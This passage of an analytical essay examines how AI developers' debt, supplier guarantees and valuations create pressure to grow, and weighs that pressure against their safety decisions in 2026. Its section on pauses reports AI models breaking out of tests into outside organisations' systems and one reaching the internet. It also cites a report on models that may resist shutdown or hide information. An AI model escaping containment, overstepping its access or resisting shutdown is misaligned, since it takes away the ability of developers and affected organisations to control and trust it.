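Anthropic's operating result is more useful here because it compares revenue with the cost of running the business. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Over the nine months, it lost about $1.3 billion, or 4% of revenue.

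### What the share price assumes

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including the shares it may issue to staff and others, a very high price for a company with an operating loss. If investors eventually pay 25 times its annual profit, and it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need $60 billion in profit and $240 billion in revenue to be worth $1.5 trillion. That revenue is about three and a half times its third-quarter rate, and reaching it would still leave investors who bought at $83 with no return.

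Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, closed at $97.17, and fell another 8.5% the next day. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* reports that by 24 November they stood at $81.90, below the offer price. Technology shares in general were falling at the time, so the drop is weak evidence about Anthropic's business. An investment manager quoted in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* said that the valuation "assumes years of rapid growth".

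Anthropic has $200 billion or more to spend, so it doesn't need outside equity for now. A lower share price would hurt it mainly if it had to raise money again or sold the notes that Broadcom has agreed to buy.

### Money with conditions

Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover its lease payments. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate is normally 9%. If Anthropic does not meet the agreement's revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom may exchange the notes for shares at 85% of the market price.

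With all $42 billion outstanding, the higher rate would cost Anthropic almost $1.7 billion more a year. The exchange terms could cost its other shareholders more. At a market price of $80, Broadcom would pay $68 a share and receive about 618 million shares, adding about 5% to the roughly 13 billion existing shares. At $40, it would pay $34 and receive about 1.2 billion, adding about 9%. Receiving more shares when the price falls resembles the protection that venture investors get in a down round. A revenue shortfall would probably also lower the share price, so Anthropic's financing would be most expensive when it most needed the money.

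Other suppliers offer money on different conditions. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes an April 2026 agreement in which Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic at once and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reaches certain milestones. In return, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud service over ten years. Google and the chipmaker AMD also link some of their funding to equipment leases or the installation of their own equipment.

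Critics call this circular financing because some of the supplier's money returns to it as sales. Lucent did something similar when it lent Winstar money to buy Lucent's telephone equipment. But Amazon's money covers a much smaller share of its customer's spending than Lucent's did. Even the full $25 billion is at most a quarter of what Anthropic agreed to spend, so Anthropic's customers or other investors must supply the rest. Amazon also received shares in Anthropic, which could become worth several times what it invested, whereas Lucent could at best get its loan back with interest.

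Some of OpenAI's funding has depended on changes to the company itself. In 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could reduce it to $20 billion if OpenAI did not convert its business into a more conventional for-profit company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the conversion that October. In early 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Of this, $35 billion depended on conditions that reportedly included listing on the stock market or achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

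Conditions tied to revenue, a public listing or AGI are all forms of staged financing, but they have different aims. A revenue condition works roughly like the usual venture deal, in which investors wait for evidence that a project is worth more money. A listing mainly gives investors a way to sell their shares, and is little evidence of whether the technology works. A condition tied to AGI rewards a company for building a more capable system, and unless the contract also sets a safety standard, the investor has to pay regardless of how safely the company built it.

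### Who lends against the chips

Other companies owe much of the debt that finances Anthropic's computing power. On 26 October, Broadcom and a group of lenders announced $63 billion of financing for a new special purpose vehicle, a company set up to own particular assets. It will buy AI chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic owes rent to the vehicle, which owes the lenders.

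Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) puts the senior loans, which are repaid first, at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total. The investment firm Blackstone is providing the committed part of the junior loans. Broadcom has agreed that if Anthropic stops paying rent and the chips sell for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, it will cover the difference.

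Suppose Anthropic defaults when the vehicle still owes $40 billion, and the chips sell for $15 billion. Broadcom has guaranteed 72.5% of the debt, or $29 billion, so it pays the $14 billion that the sale doesn't cover. If the senior loans still make up 69% of the debt, the senior lenders are owed $27.6 billion and are repaid in full. The junior lenders are owed $12.4 billion and receive the remaining $1.4 billion.

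The chips' resale value is a serious question. They are TPUs, which Google designed and Broadcom produces. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told *Fortune* that they would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them. If Anthropic were failing because demand for AI had collapsed, other customers would probably not want many chips of either kind.

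Broadcom had already guaranteed up to $29 billion in an earlier $35 billion deal. It guaranteed up to about $43 billion in the new one, so it could owe as much as $72 billion if both deals failed. The ratings agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that several such deals in a short time would increase its risk. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, notes that these guarantees may make each lender safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

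Supplier guarantees may also weaken the kind of restraint that banks seem to have placed on indebted oil companies. Senior lenders to the Anthropic financing vehicle have less reason to watch Anthropic as long as they trust Broadcom to pay. Broadcom has a strong reason to watch Anthropic, but it also earns money when Anthropic orders more chips.

Lenders are wary of Anthropic's own debt. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported that in September bankers were pressing both companies to win investment-grade ratings quickly. Many pension funds and insurers can buy only bonds with such a rating. KBRA had rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one step below investment grade. In November, managers of large bond funds told *The Wall Street Journal* that they expected a similar rating from the three main agencies, which had not yet announced one. Some junior debt linked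 to Anthropic has traded at yields above 10%.

A low rating would make borrowing more expensive, but it could also let lenders keep some control. Anthropic's credit line comes with guarantees and restrictions that can lapse if two of the three main credit rating agencies rate it investment grade.

### Oracle, CoreWeave and the wider debt

Cloud companies have taken on similar risks for OpenAI. In 2025, Oracle agreed to supply the company with about $300 billion of computing power over roughly five years. That is around $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's revenue of $57 billion in its 2025 financial year. Oracle has to build most of the data centres before OpenAI pays to use them, and has borrowed heavily to do so.

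CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, signed contracts worth $22.4 billion with OpenAI in 2025. It borrows against its chips and its customers' contracts. Its lenders are relying partly on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money, though they may never have dealt with OpenAI.

Anthropic also depends on its suppliers' ability to raise money. It warned investors that these suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips and build data centres. If they cannot get it, they may deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all. Anthropic would then avoid some payments, since under several contracts it pays only for delivered capacity, but it could lose the growth it needs to pay for the rest.

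In January 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, described an industry-wide shift from funding AI investment with cash flow to funding it with debt. A growing part of this debt was private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. The BIS noted that lenders were charging AI companies about as much as other borrowers, while share prices implied very high future profits. It reasoned that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits. The high yields on Anthropic's junior debt suggest that by November some lenders were charging for the risk.

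### OpenAI's need for the next round

OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 50% more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss, which excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, was $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relays a CNBC report. Even without that pay, OpenAI's costs were more than twice its revenue. Anthropic, with revenue of $17 billion, was close to breaking even.

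In March, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In the autumn it asked investors for up to $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described an initial $11 billion on 6 November, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* put the total at $15 billion by the following week. The new valuation of $1.25 trillion was 47% above March's, but investors supplied only half the maximum OpenAI had sought.

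If OpenAI's cash outflow equalled its adjusted operating loss, $15 billion would last about four months, and the $122 billion from March would last nearly three years if investors paid all of it. Actual cash use could be higher or lower, because an operating loss excludes some cash spending, such as purchases of buildings and equipment, and includes some non-cash costs.

OpenAI also plans to spend much more on compute. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A few months later, the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. The two figures cover different periods and may include different things, so the gap between them shouldn't be read as a cut of $800 billion. They also aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion, which is a total of contracts reported in a document that securities law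 requires to be accurate.

Growth could still rescue OpenAI's finances. In October it told investors that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Reuters, as cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. It had also cut the prices of its cheaper models and said that customers used them more as a result. But if OpenAI halves a price, revenue rises only if usage more than doubles, and serving the extra usage takes more compute.

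### SpaceX, Google and Meta

SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, competes with Anthropic through its Grok models and also rents it chips. Anthropic will pay about $37 billion a year for these at full delivery. SpaceX raised about $86 billion in its June listing, including extra shares. It also earns money from rocket launches and satellite internet, so it can keep operating if Grok has few customers. But Anthropic will soon be able to leave at 90 days' notice. If SpaceX has borrowed or built on the assumption that Anthropic will stay until 2029, it faces the same problem that Anthropic has with its own customers.

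Google and Meta can pay for AI with profits from other businesses, mainly advertising. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, and Meta made about $60 billion. Even so, both have begun to use outside money. Google announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In 2025, Meta raised about $27 billion for a data centre in Louisiana through a financing vehicle mostly owned by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta will rent the data centre.

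Google's position also depends partly on other developers. It owns shares in Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose a contract worth at least $114.5 billion and much of the value of its stake. The loss would be large, but Google makes more than $100 billion a year and could probably still pay its bills.

### Where each developer's dependence comes from

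The developers differ in which of the three sources of growth dependence matters most to them.

| Developer | Debts to service | Costs committed before revenue | Need for a high valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chip leases, and possible notes to Broadcom | Very large, and mostly firm | Low while its cash lasts |
| OpenAI | Less important than its losses | Very large plans, with some firm contracts | High, because it needs investors to cover its losses |
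| SpaceX | Unclear how much depends on AI | Data centres partly rented to a rival | Moderate, with income from other businesses |
| Google and Meta | Growing, but small beside their profits | Very large, but mostly affordable | Low |

Anthropic depends on growth mainly because its present revenue will not cover the payments its contracts require later in the decade, and it cannot cancel most of those contracts. OpenAI's dependence is more immediate. It needs investors to keep funding losses larger than its revenue, and they will probably do so only if they expect it to become much bigger.

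AI spending is mostly a choice for Google and Meta. Either could stop expanding its data centres and still pay what it owes from advertising revenue, although its share price would probably fall. Growth dependence therefore does not explain their AI spending well. They are more likely to be spending because they fear losing to a rival, as the established British railways did. Anthropic and OpenAI may feel that fear too, in addition to the pressure to pay their bills.

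## What AI developers have done under this pressure

If growth dependence makes AI developers take more risk, their recent conduct should show three patterns. Developers would make riskier choices when money gets tighter. Anthropic and OpenAI, which need growth, would take more risks than Google and Meta, which can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses. And companies that need growth would rarely hold back a model when the delay is expensive.

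We can check these predictions against the events of 2026, when developers rewrote safety policies, paused training and delayed releases. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies, which are more likely to announce a pause than a skipped test. The public record therefore probably makes developers look more careful than they were.

### A pledge withdrawn while money was plentiful

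In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which based the safeguards its models would need on their dangerous abilities. The policy implied that Anthropic would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not keeping up. On 24 February 2026, the company removed this commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June essay on the policy's history, says Anthropic replaced it with safety goals that the company calls ambitious but non-binding, regular risk reports, and outside review in certain cases. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, adds that the company would still hold back a dangerous model, but only while it believed it had "a significant lead".

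Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as the reason. He told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this argument, a company that pauses by itself hands the lead to developers with weaker protections. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, largely agreed and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

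Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the month it dropped the pledge. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that investors who pay such a price expect growth that a pause would interrupt. It also points out that Anthropic loosened the policy in steps, each at a higher valuation. In October 2024, the company replaced some numerical limits with descriptive ones, and SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

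In 2023, Anthropic promised to define each safety level before releasing a model that needed the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without the promised detailed definition of the next level. Anthropic replied that a later version of the policy had replaced the promise and that the company had defined the relevant capability thresholds.

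This sequence is weak evidence that finance caused the changes. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose, but so did the abilities of its models and the strength of its rivals, and these trends match the loosening of the policy equally well. The policy's first version also reserved Anthropic's right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. The company was then worth about $4 billion, roughly a hundredth of its value in February 2026, so it was worried about competition long before it owed suppliers hundreds of billions.

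The timing also contradicts the prediction that risky choices follow tighter finance. Anthropic withdrew the pledge when investors were eager to give it money, so a shortage of cash can't have been the reason. If finance mattered, it was probably through those investors' expectations, as in Jensen's account of managers who try to live up to an inflated share price.

### What executives have said about the pressure

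Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company also told them that its revenue depends on launching new models and that slow growth could strain its cash. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Wharton professor David Hsu, who said the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety".

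These warnings describe both the financial pressure and the danger, but Anthropic did not tell investors that the pressure would cause the danger. Companies also list far more risks than they expect to happen, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings show that Anthropic's executives and lawyers thought such a failure was possible, but give little indication of how likely they thought it was.

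Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info* reports Anthropic's disclosure that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a single week in July went to safety work. That share looks small for a company founded to make AI safe, but the week may have been unusual, and some safety research depends more on staff than on computing power. Without the same figure for Google or Meta, we also can't tell whether financial pressure lowered Anthropic's share.

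The company also admitted that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This is Shavell's problem of a company that could cause more damage than it can pay for, a problem that does not depend on debt or a need to grow.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the most direct statement about financial pressure on 29 September, when he said that OpenAI would not list its shares until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models. He did not want "additional pressure" while the company worked out how to make such claims, according to Raj (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*. He also thought that waiting too long to list would be bad for the world.

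Altman has faced this pressure himself, so his view that investors' expectations could compete with safety deserves some weight. But he had other reasons to delay going public. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, says *The New York Times* reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a listing in 2027. A main consideration then was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and quickly tumbled. By September, safety may have been the real reason, or it may have been a more flattering explanation for a delay that already made sense given the market. Altman also told *Fortune* earlier in September that OpenAI felt no pressure to go public.

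OpenAI still faces the pressure as a private company, since it was seeking $30 billion from private investors in the same week. But it does not have to explain a late model to shareholders every quarter. That could matter for safety, because in the injury study by Caskey and Ozel, workplaces were most dangerous at companies that just met analysts' forecasts.

### Pauses, a shelved model and a delayed one

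In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and of four other services. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

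OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI has since trained these models without internet access. During the pause, it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of the model, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

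Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It later delayed releasing some new models until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to misuse a model. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

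| Decision | Length | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training of models meant for release (August) | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Break-ins during a test, and evidence of Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments (August) | Several weeks | Its discovery that models had entered three organisations' systems |
| OpenAI postpones its listing (September) | Until 2027 at the earliest | Safety incidents, and weak markets |
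| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | 11 days | A model's escape to the internet |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Not known | Concerns among its researchers |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model (November) | At least six weeks | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

Restraint of this kind used to be rare. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking developers to pause for six months. According to Lawfare, tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns.

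All six decisions in the table came within about four months, while Anthropic's commitments to suppliers were growing quickly. Four were at least partly responses to incidents, so a rising sense of danger explains the timing of this restraint better than developers' finances do. For the same reason, most of the restraint came too late to prevent the first break-ins.

The November delay surprised some close observers of Anthropic. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* had argued that nobody could hold back the company's next training run, and mentioned a prediction market that put the chance of a pause at about 2%. After reading the prospectus in October, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would not slow development on its own.

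The essay sets three conditions for a real pause. It must apply to building the next model, begin before release, and follow a rule that the company accepted in advance. Anthropic's delay meets the first two, but Amodei presented it as a choice to meet a higher standard, which leaves the company free to choose differently next time. Delaying the start of training is also easier than stopping a run that has already used billions of dollars of computing power.

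### What holding back cost

OpenAI says that its August pause was very expensive. Its costs in the third quarter were about $21 billion, or $1.6 billion a week. If the two-week pause wasted 25% of the company's spending during that time, it cost roughly $0.8 billion, or 5% of the $15 billion that the company raised in November. The true figure could be much lower, because smaller training runs continued, or higher if the pause delayed products that customers would have bought. OpenAI's revenue still grew by half in the third quarter.

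Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells. It will cost Anthropic revenue later if the next model arrives six weeks late. In October, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion. If it kept rising at that rate and the delay pushed all future growth back by six weeks, annualised revenue at any later date would be about $14 billion lower than without the delay. Existing models also bring growth, so this probably overstates the loss, unless a rival uses the time to take Anthropic's customers.

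Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. But the delay put none of its payments at risk, because its financial cushion would last about four years without any growth.

In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide for several weeks. Withdrawing a product in use should cost a company more than postponing one that does not exist yet. Even so, Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter. It might have grown faster without the suspension, but the company was in no danger of missing a payment.

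Investors did not punish the November delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45 (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), which added roughly $190 billion to the company's value, given its about 13 billion shares. This is evidence against the idea that shareholders will not tolerate a pause. However, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought them overblown. Investors may have bought the shares because of the rumours, or because a model that needs extra security sounds powerful.

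*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that investors reward safety when they can see it. In February, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance at home or for fully autonomous weapons, and lost a $200 million contract. By late May, its valuation had risen from $380 billion to $965 billion. The refusal did not cause most of that increase, but it evidently did not deter investors. According to the essay, investors probably would not reward restraint during training, because they usually cannot see it. The November delay was restraint during training, but Anthropic made it visible by announcing it. If investors reward only announced caution, a company that needs a high valuation has a reason to announce delays and less reason to spend money on checks that nobody will hear about.

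Neither developer was short of money when it paused. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, and Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days before Amodei's announcement. According to the theory of growth dependence, pressure is strongest when growth falls short and cash is running out. Neither company reached that point in 2026. Their pauses show that well-funded developers will accept delays of several weeks, but not what either company would do if a delay meant missing a payment to Google or Amazon.

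OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra while it was asking investors for more money is harder to explain by pressure to expand, because a company eager to impress investors would want to show them its newest model. The decision fits Chen's finding that startups become more cautious when they worry about funding, though another public failure might also have frightened investors away.

### Developers with other profits

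Google and Meta are the best available comparison, because advertising pays for most of their AI spending. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from all four companies entered outside organisations' systems during tests. If dependence on new capital were the main cause of carelessness, Google's and Meta's models should have caused fewer incidents than the other two companies' models.

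| Developer | Needs new capital? | Outside organisations entered | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, to cover its losses | Hugging Face and four other services | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own models |
| Anthropic | Not for several years, but has very large commitments | Three | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Google | No | Three | *The Wall Street Journal* made inquiries |
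| Meta | No | One | Meta blamed an error in setting up the test |

Google has a steady income, but it did not disclose its May incidents until 18 September.

OpenAI's record looks worse when more kinds of incident are counted. By October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But it had begun a broad review of its models' behaviour after July, and a company that searches harder will find more incidents. Rose faced the same difficulty with airlines that could choose which incidents to report.

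We also need to know how many tests each company ran to calculate comparable rates. Anthropic found break-ins at three organisations in 141,000 runs, or about one for every 47,000. A developer with identical practices that had run only 20,000 tests would have about a 65% chance of finding none, and would wrongly look safer.

Comparing the four developers over one year cannot settle whether growth dependence causes risky behaviour, even if the results fit the claim. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI ranked as the two most careless. A random ranking would produce that result one time in six, since four companies form six possible pairs. The companies also differ in age, size, number of products and the abilities of their models. The comparison can only count against strong versions of the claim, such as the idea that steady profits are enough to keep a developer careful.

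### Competition, belief, officials and mistakes

Competition would produce much of the same behaviour without any financial dependence. Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down or race. Each gets 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 2 and the other gets 10. In this prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down.

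Neither developer in the example has any debts. Now suppose one of them needs at least 4 to pay its suppliers. It would still race, but slowing down while the other raced would now ruin it instead of just costing it money. Growth dependence can therefore strengthen an existing competitive pressure. It also makes it harder for the company to do what Anthropic did in November and act against that pressure.

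Kaplan's explanation for dropping the pledge fits this example closely. But competition cannot explain everything developers do, because Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down without an agreement that their rivals would too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei accepts that commercial competition can push developers to lower their standards. He thinks a leading company can counteract this by setting an example that others have to match to attract staff and customers.

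Many people at these companies also believe that AI will soon become far more powerful, partly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. People who expect this to continue have a reason to hurry, so that a less careful developer does not build far more powerful AI first, but also a reason to pause for safety checks. When OpenAI announced its August pause, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, described to reporters an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the field (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

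The belief that AI will become very valuable could explain heavy spending at Google and Meta as well as at Anthropic and OpenAI. This belief is hard to separate from financial pressure, because it leads companies to sign contracts for years of computing power, and those contracts give executives a financial reason to keep believing it.

Some of the restraint may have come from government pressure. Besides issuing the order against Anthropic's models, officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, according to a July report in Fortune (2026). OpenAI told the administration voluntarily when it slowed Astra in August, but it already knew officials could intervene. A company that expects the government to stop a release may prefer to stop it first and set the terms itself. Government pressure can also favor less restraint, as it did when the military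 wanted fewer limits on Claude.

Ordinary mistakes, which engineers make whatever their company's finances, are enough to explain some incidents. Configuration errors contributed to incidents at Meta in August and at OpenAI in September. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which the company said it had since fixed.

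Staff may make more errors when they are rushed, however, so an error does not rule out financial pressure. To find out whether that pressure contributed, researchers would need to know how much time staff had to prepare and check each test, and whether that time shrank when the company's finances worsened. No developer has published such records.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, also warns that rapid development can pressure companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. That pressure would apply as much to a highly profitable developer as to one that needs investors.

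A profit-maximising company may spend too little on safety even if it can pay all its bills. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each customer. More training data reduces costly errors, such as bad legal advice from a travel agent's chatbot, though each addition helps less than the one before.

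Suppose extra training costs the developer 8 and saves its customers 12. If the developer negotiates to keep half of that saving, it earns only 6, so it does not do the training, even though it and its customers would together have gained 4. The customers, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants an advantage over its competitors.

Tsoy's model covers minor errors, not catastrophes. It assumes that the developer is not liable for accidents, although an extension that makes the developer liable gives similar results. The developer in the model has no debts or fixed commitments. It underinvests because it receives only part of the benefit, and larger cash reserves would not change that.

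## What weakens the link between growth dependence and risk

Remedies for risky expansion address different parts of the problem. Extra cash can keep a company from missing a payment, but it gives the company no reason to care about people it might harm. A safety inspector may find a dangerous model but can't fix the company's shortage of money.

### Cushions, flexible contracts and capital rules

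The most direct remedy is to make the company less dependent on growth. The company whose commitments doubled each year started with 50 in cash and owed 70, 140 and 280 over three years. At 50% growth, it ran out of money in year three. If it could have cancelled 40% of that year's payments, it would have owed 168 and could have paid that from the 172.5 it had available.

Suppliers charge for the right to cancel because they may have to find another customer. If the supplier had added 10% to every payment in return for a right to cancel in year three, the company would have been 6 short in year two and would have failed before it could cancel.

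Interest offsets part of the cost of keeping a larger cash reserve. Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash in the first half of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. The main cost falls on existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink when the company sells shares to raise the money. A reserve delays a shortfall, but it may not make managers careful. Large Japanese shipbuilders expanded when they missed their profit targets, and eToys built far too much capacity after its listing.

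Governments already require banks to have a cushion. Under international rules, a bank must have common equity (owners' capital) of at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. A similar rule for AI developers might let a company sign only contracts it could pay for without growing. The company in the example has 50 in cash and 70 left each year after variable costs, so it could commit to 260 over three years instead of 490. This would end its dependence on growth, but if customers arrived as fast as it hoped, it could serve only about a third of them by year three.

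In 2011, European regulators told large banks to raise their capital to 9% of risk-weighted assets. Gropp, Mosk, Ongena and Wix (2019), in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, found that the banks reached that ratio mainly by lending less, and raised little new capital. An AI developer that reacted the same way would order less computing power.

Capital rules favour companies that are already rich. Google could satisfy almost any rule from its advertising profits. Anthropic would pass a mild rule. At the end of September, its cash and short-term investments were nearly twice the commitments due within a year, according to figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A new developer might never be allowed to order enough chips to compete with them. The timing of a rule also matters. China's borrowing limits,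 for example, hit Evergrande after it had taken buyers' money for homes it had not built.

### Making companies pay for accidents

A company that can't pay for the damage it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Compulsory insurance, or money set aside in advance for victims, is meant to make its owners prefer safer choices.

Boomhower (2019) found good evidence for this in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, a study of oil and gas producers in Texas. Small producers could once go bankrupt and leave the state to pay for sealing their wells and cleaning up. The state then began to require producers to post a bond or similar security to cover those costs. Some small producers, often those with poor environmental records, left the industry, and pollution by small producers fell. Larger companies, which pump most of the oil, changed little. The rule did favour incumbents, but some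 of the companies it drove out had been profitable only because they could avoid paying for the damage they caused.

Insurers can estimate the cost of a leaking well from thousands of earlier leaks, but they have no such record for a catastrophe caused by AI. Suppose a developer wants $10 billion of cover. If the chance of a claim is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected cost is $1 million a year, and if it is 1 in 100, the expected cost is $100 million. An insurer that can't tell which estimate is closer will charge near the top of the range or refuse to insure the developer. It also can't offer a careful developer a discount unless it knows which precautions work.

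American nuclear law deals with a similar problem by making the industry insure itself. The owner of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to worry about the others' safety. But the law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount, so victims or taxpayers would bear any costs above it. A similar pool for AI developers would also depend on companies that might be short of money when they had to contribute.

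The government could try to make those companies more careful by requiring them to post the money in advance, but this would reduce their cushions. If the company in the example had to set aside 20 of its 50 in cash for possible victims, it would run out of money in year two instead of year three. This would bring it closer to the point where desperate owners gamble.

### Owners who gain nothing from a gamble

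In the two-project example, the owners of a company that owed 100 preferred the gamble because its lenders would bear the loss. If the lenders also owned the company, they would receive all the gains and bear all the losses, so they would choose the safe project.

Many American savings associations belonged to their depositors, who were also their lenders. In *Organizational Form and Risk Taking in the Savings and Loan Industry*, Esty (1997) compared them with shareholder-owned associations, whose profits varied more. When depositor-owned associations converted to shareholder ownership, they put more money into risky assets and their profits became more variable.

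Managers who already wanted to take more risk may have converted their associations to stock ownership for that reason, so ownership may not explain the whole change in risk-taking. Insured depositors also had little to lose from a gamble. But the managers of a depositor-owned association had no shares that would rise in value if a gamble succeeded, and this may have mattered more than who formally owned the association.

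An association without shareholders can build up capital only from its profits, because it has no shares to sell. Relying on profits would hardly work for a company that must order chips long before it has customers. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2019 it created a business that could accept investors' money because it needed far more than donors would give.

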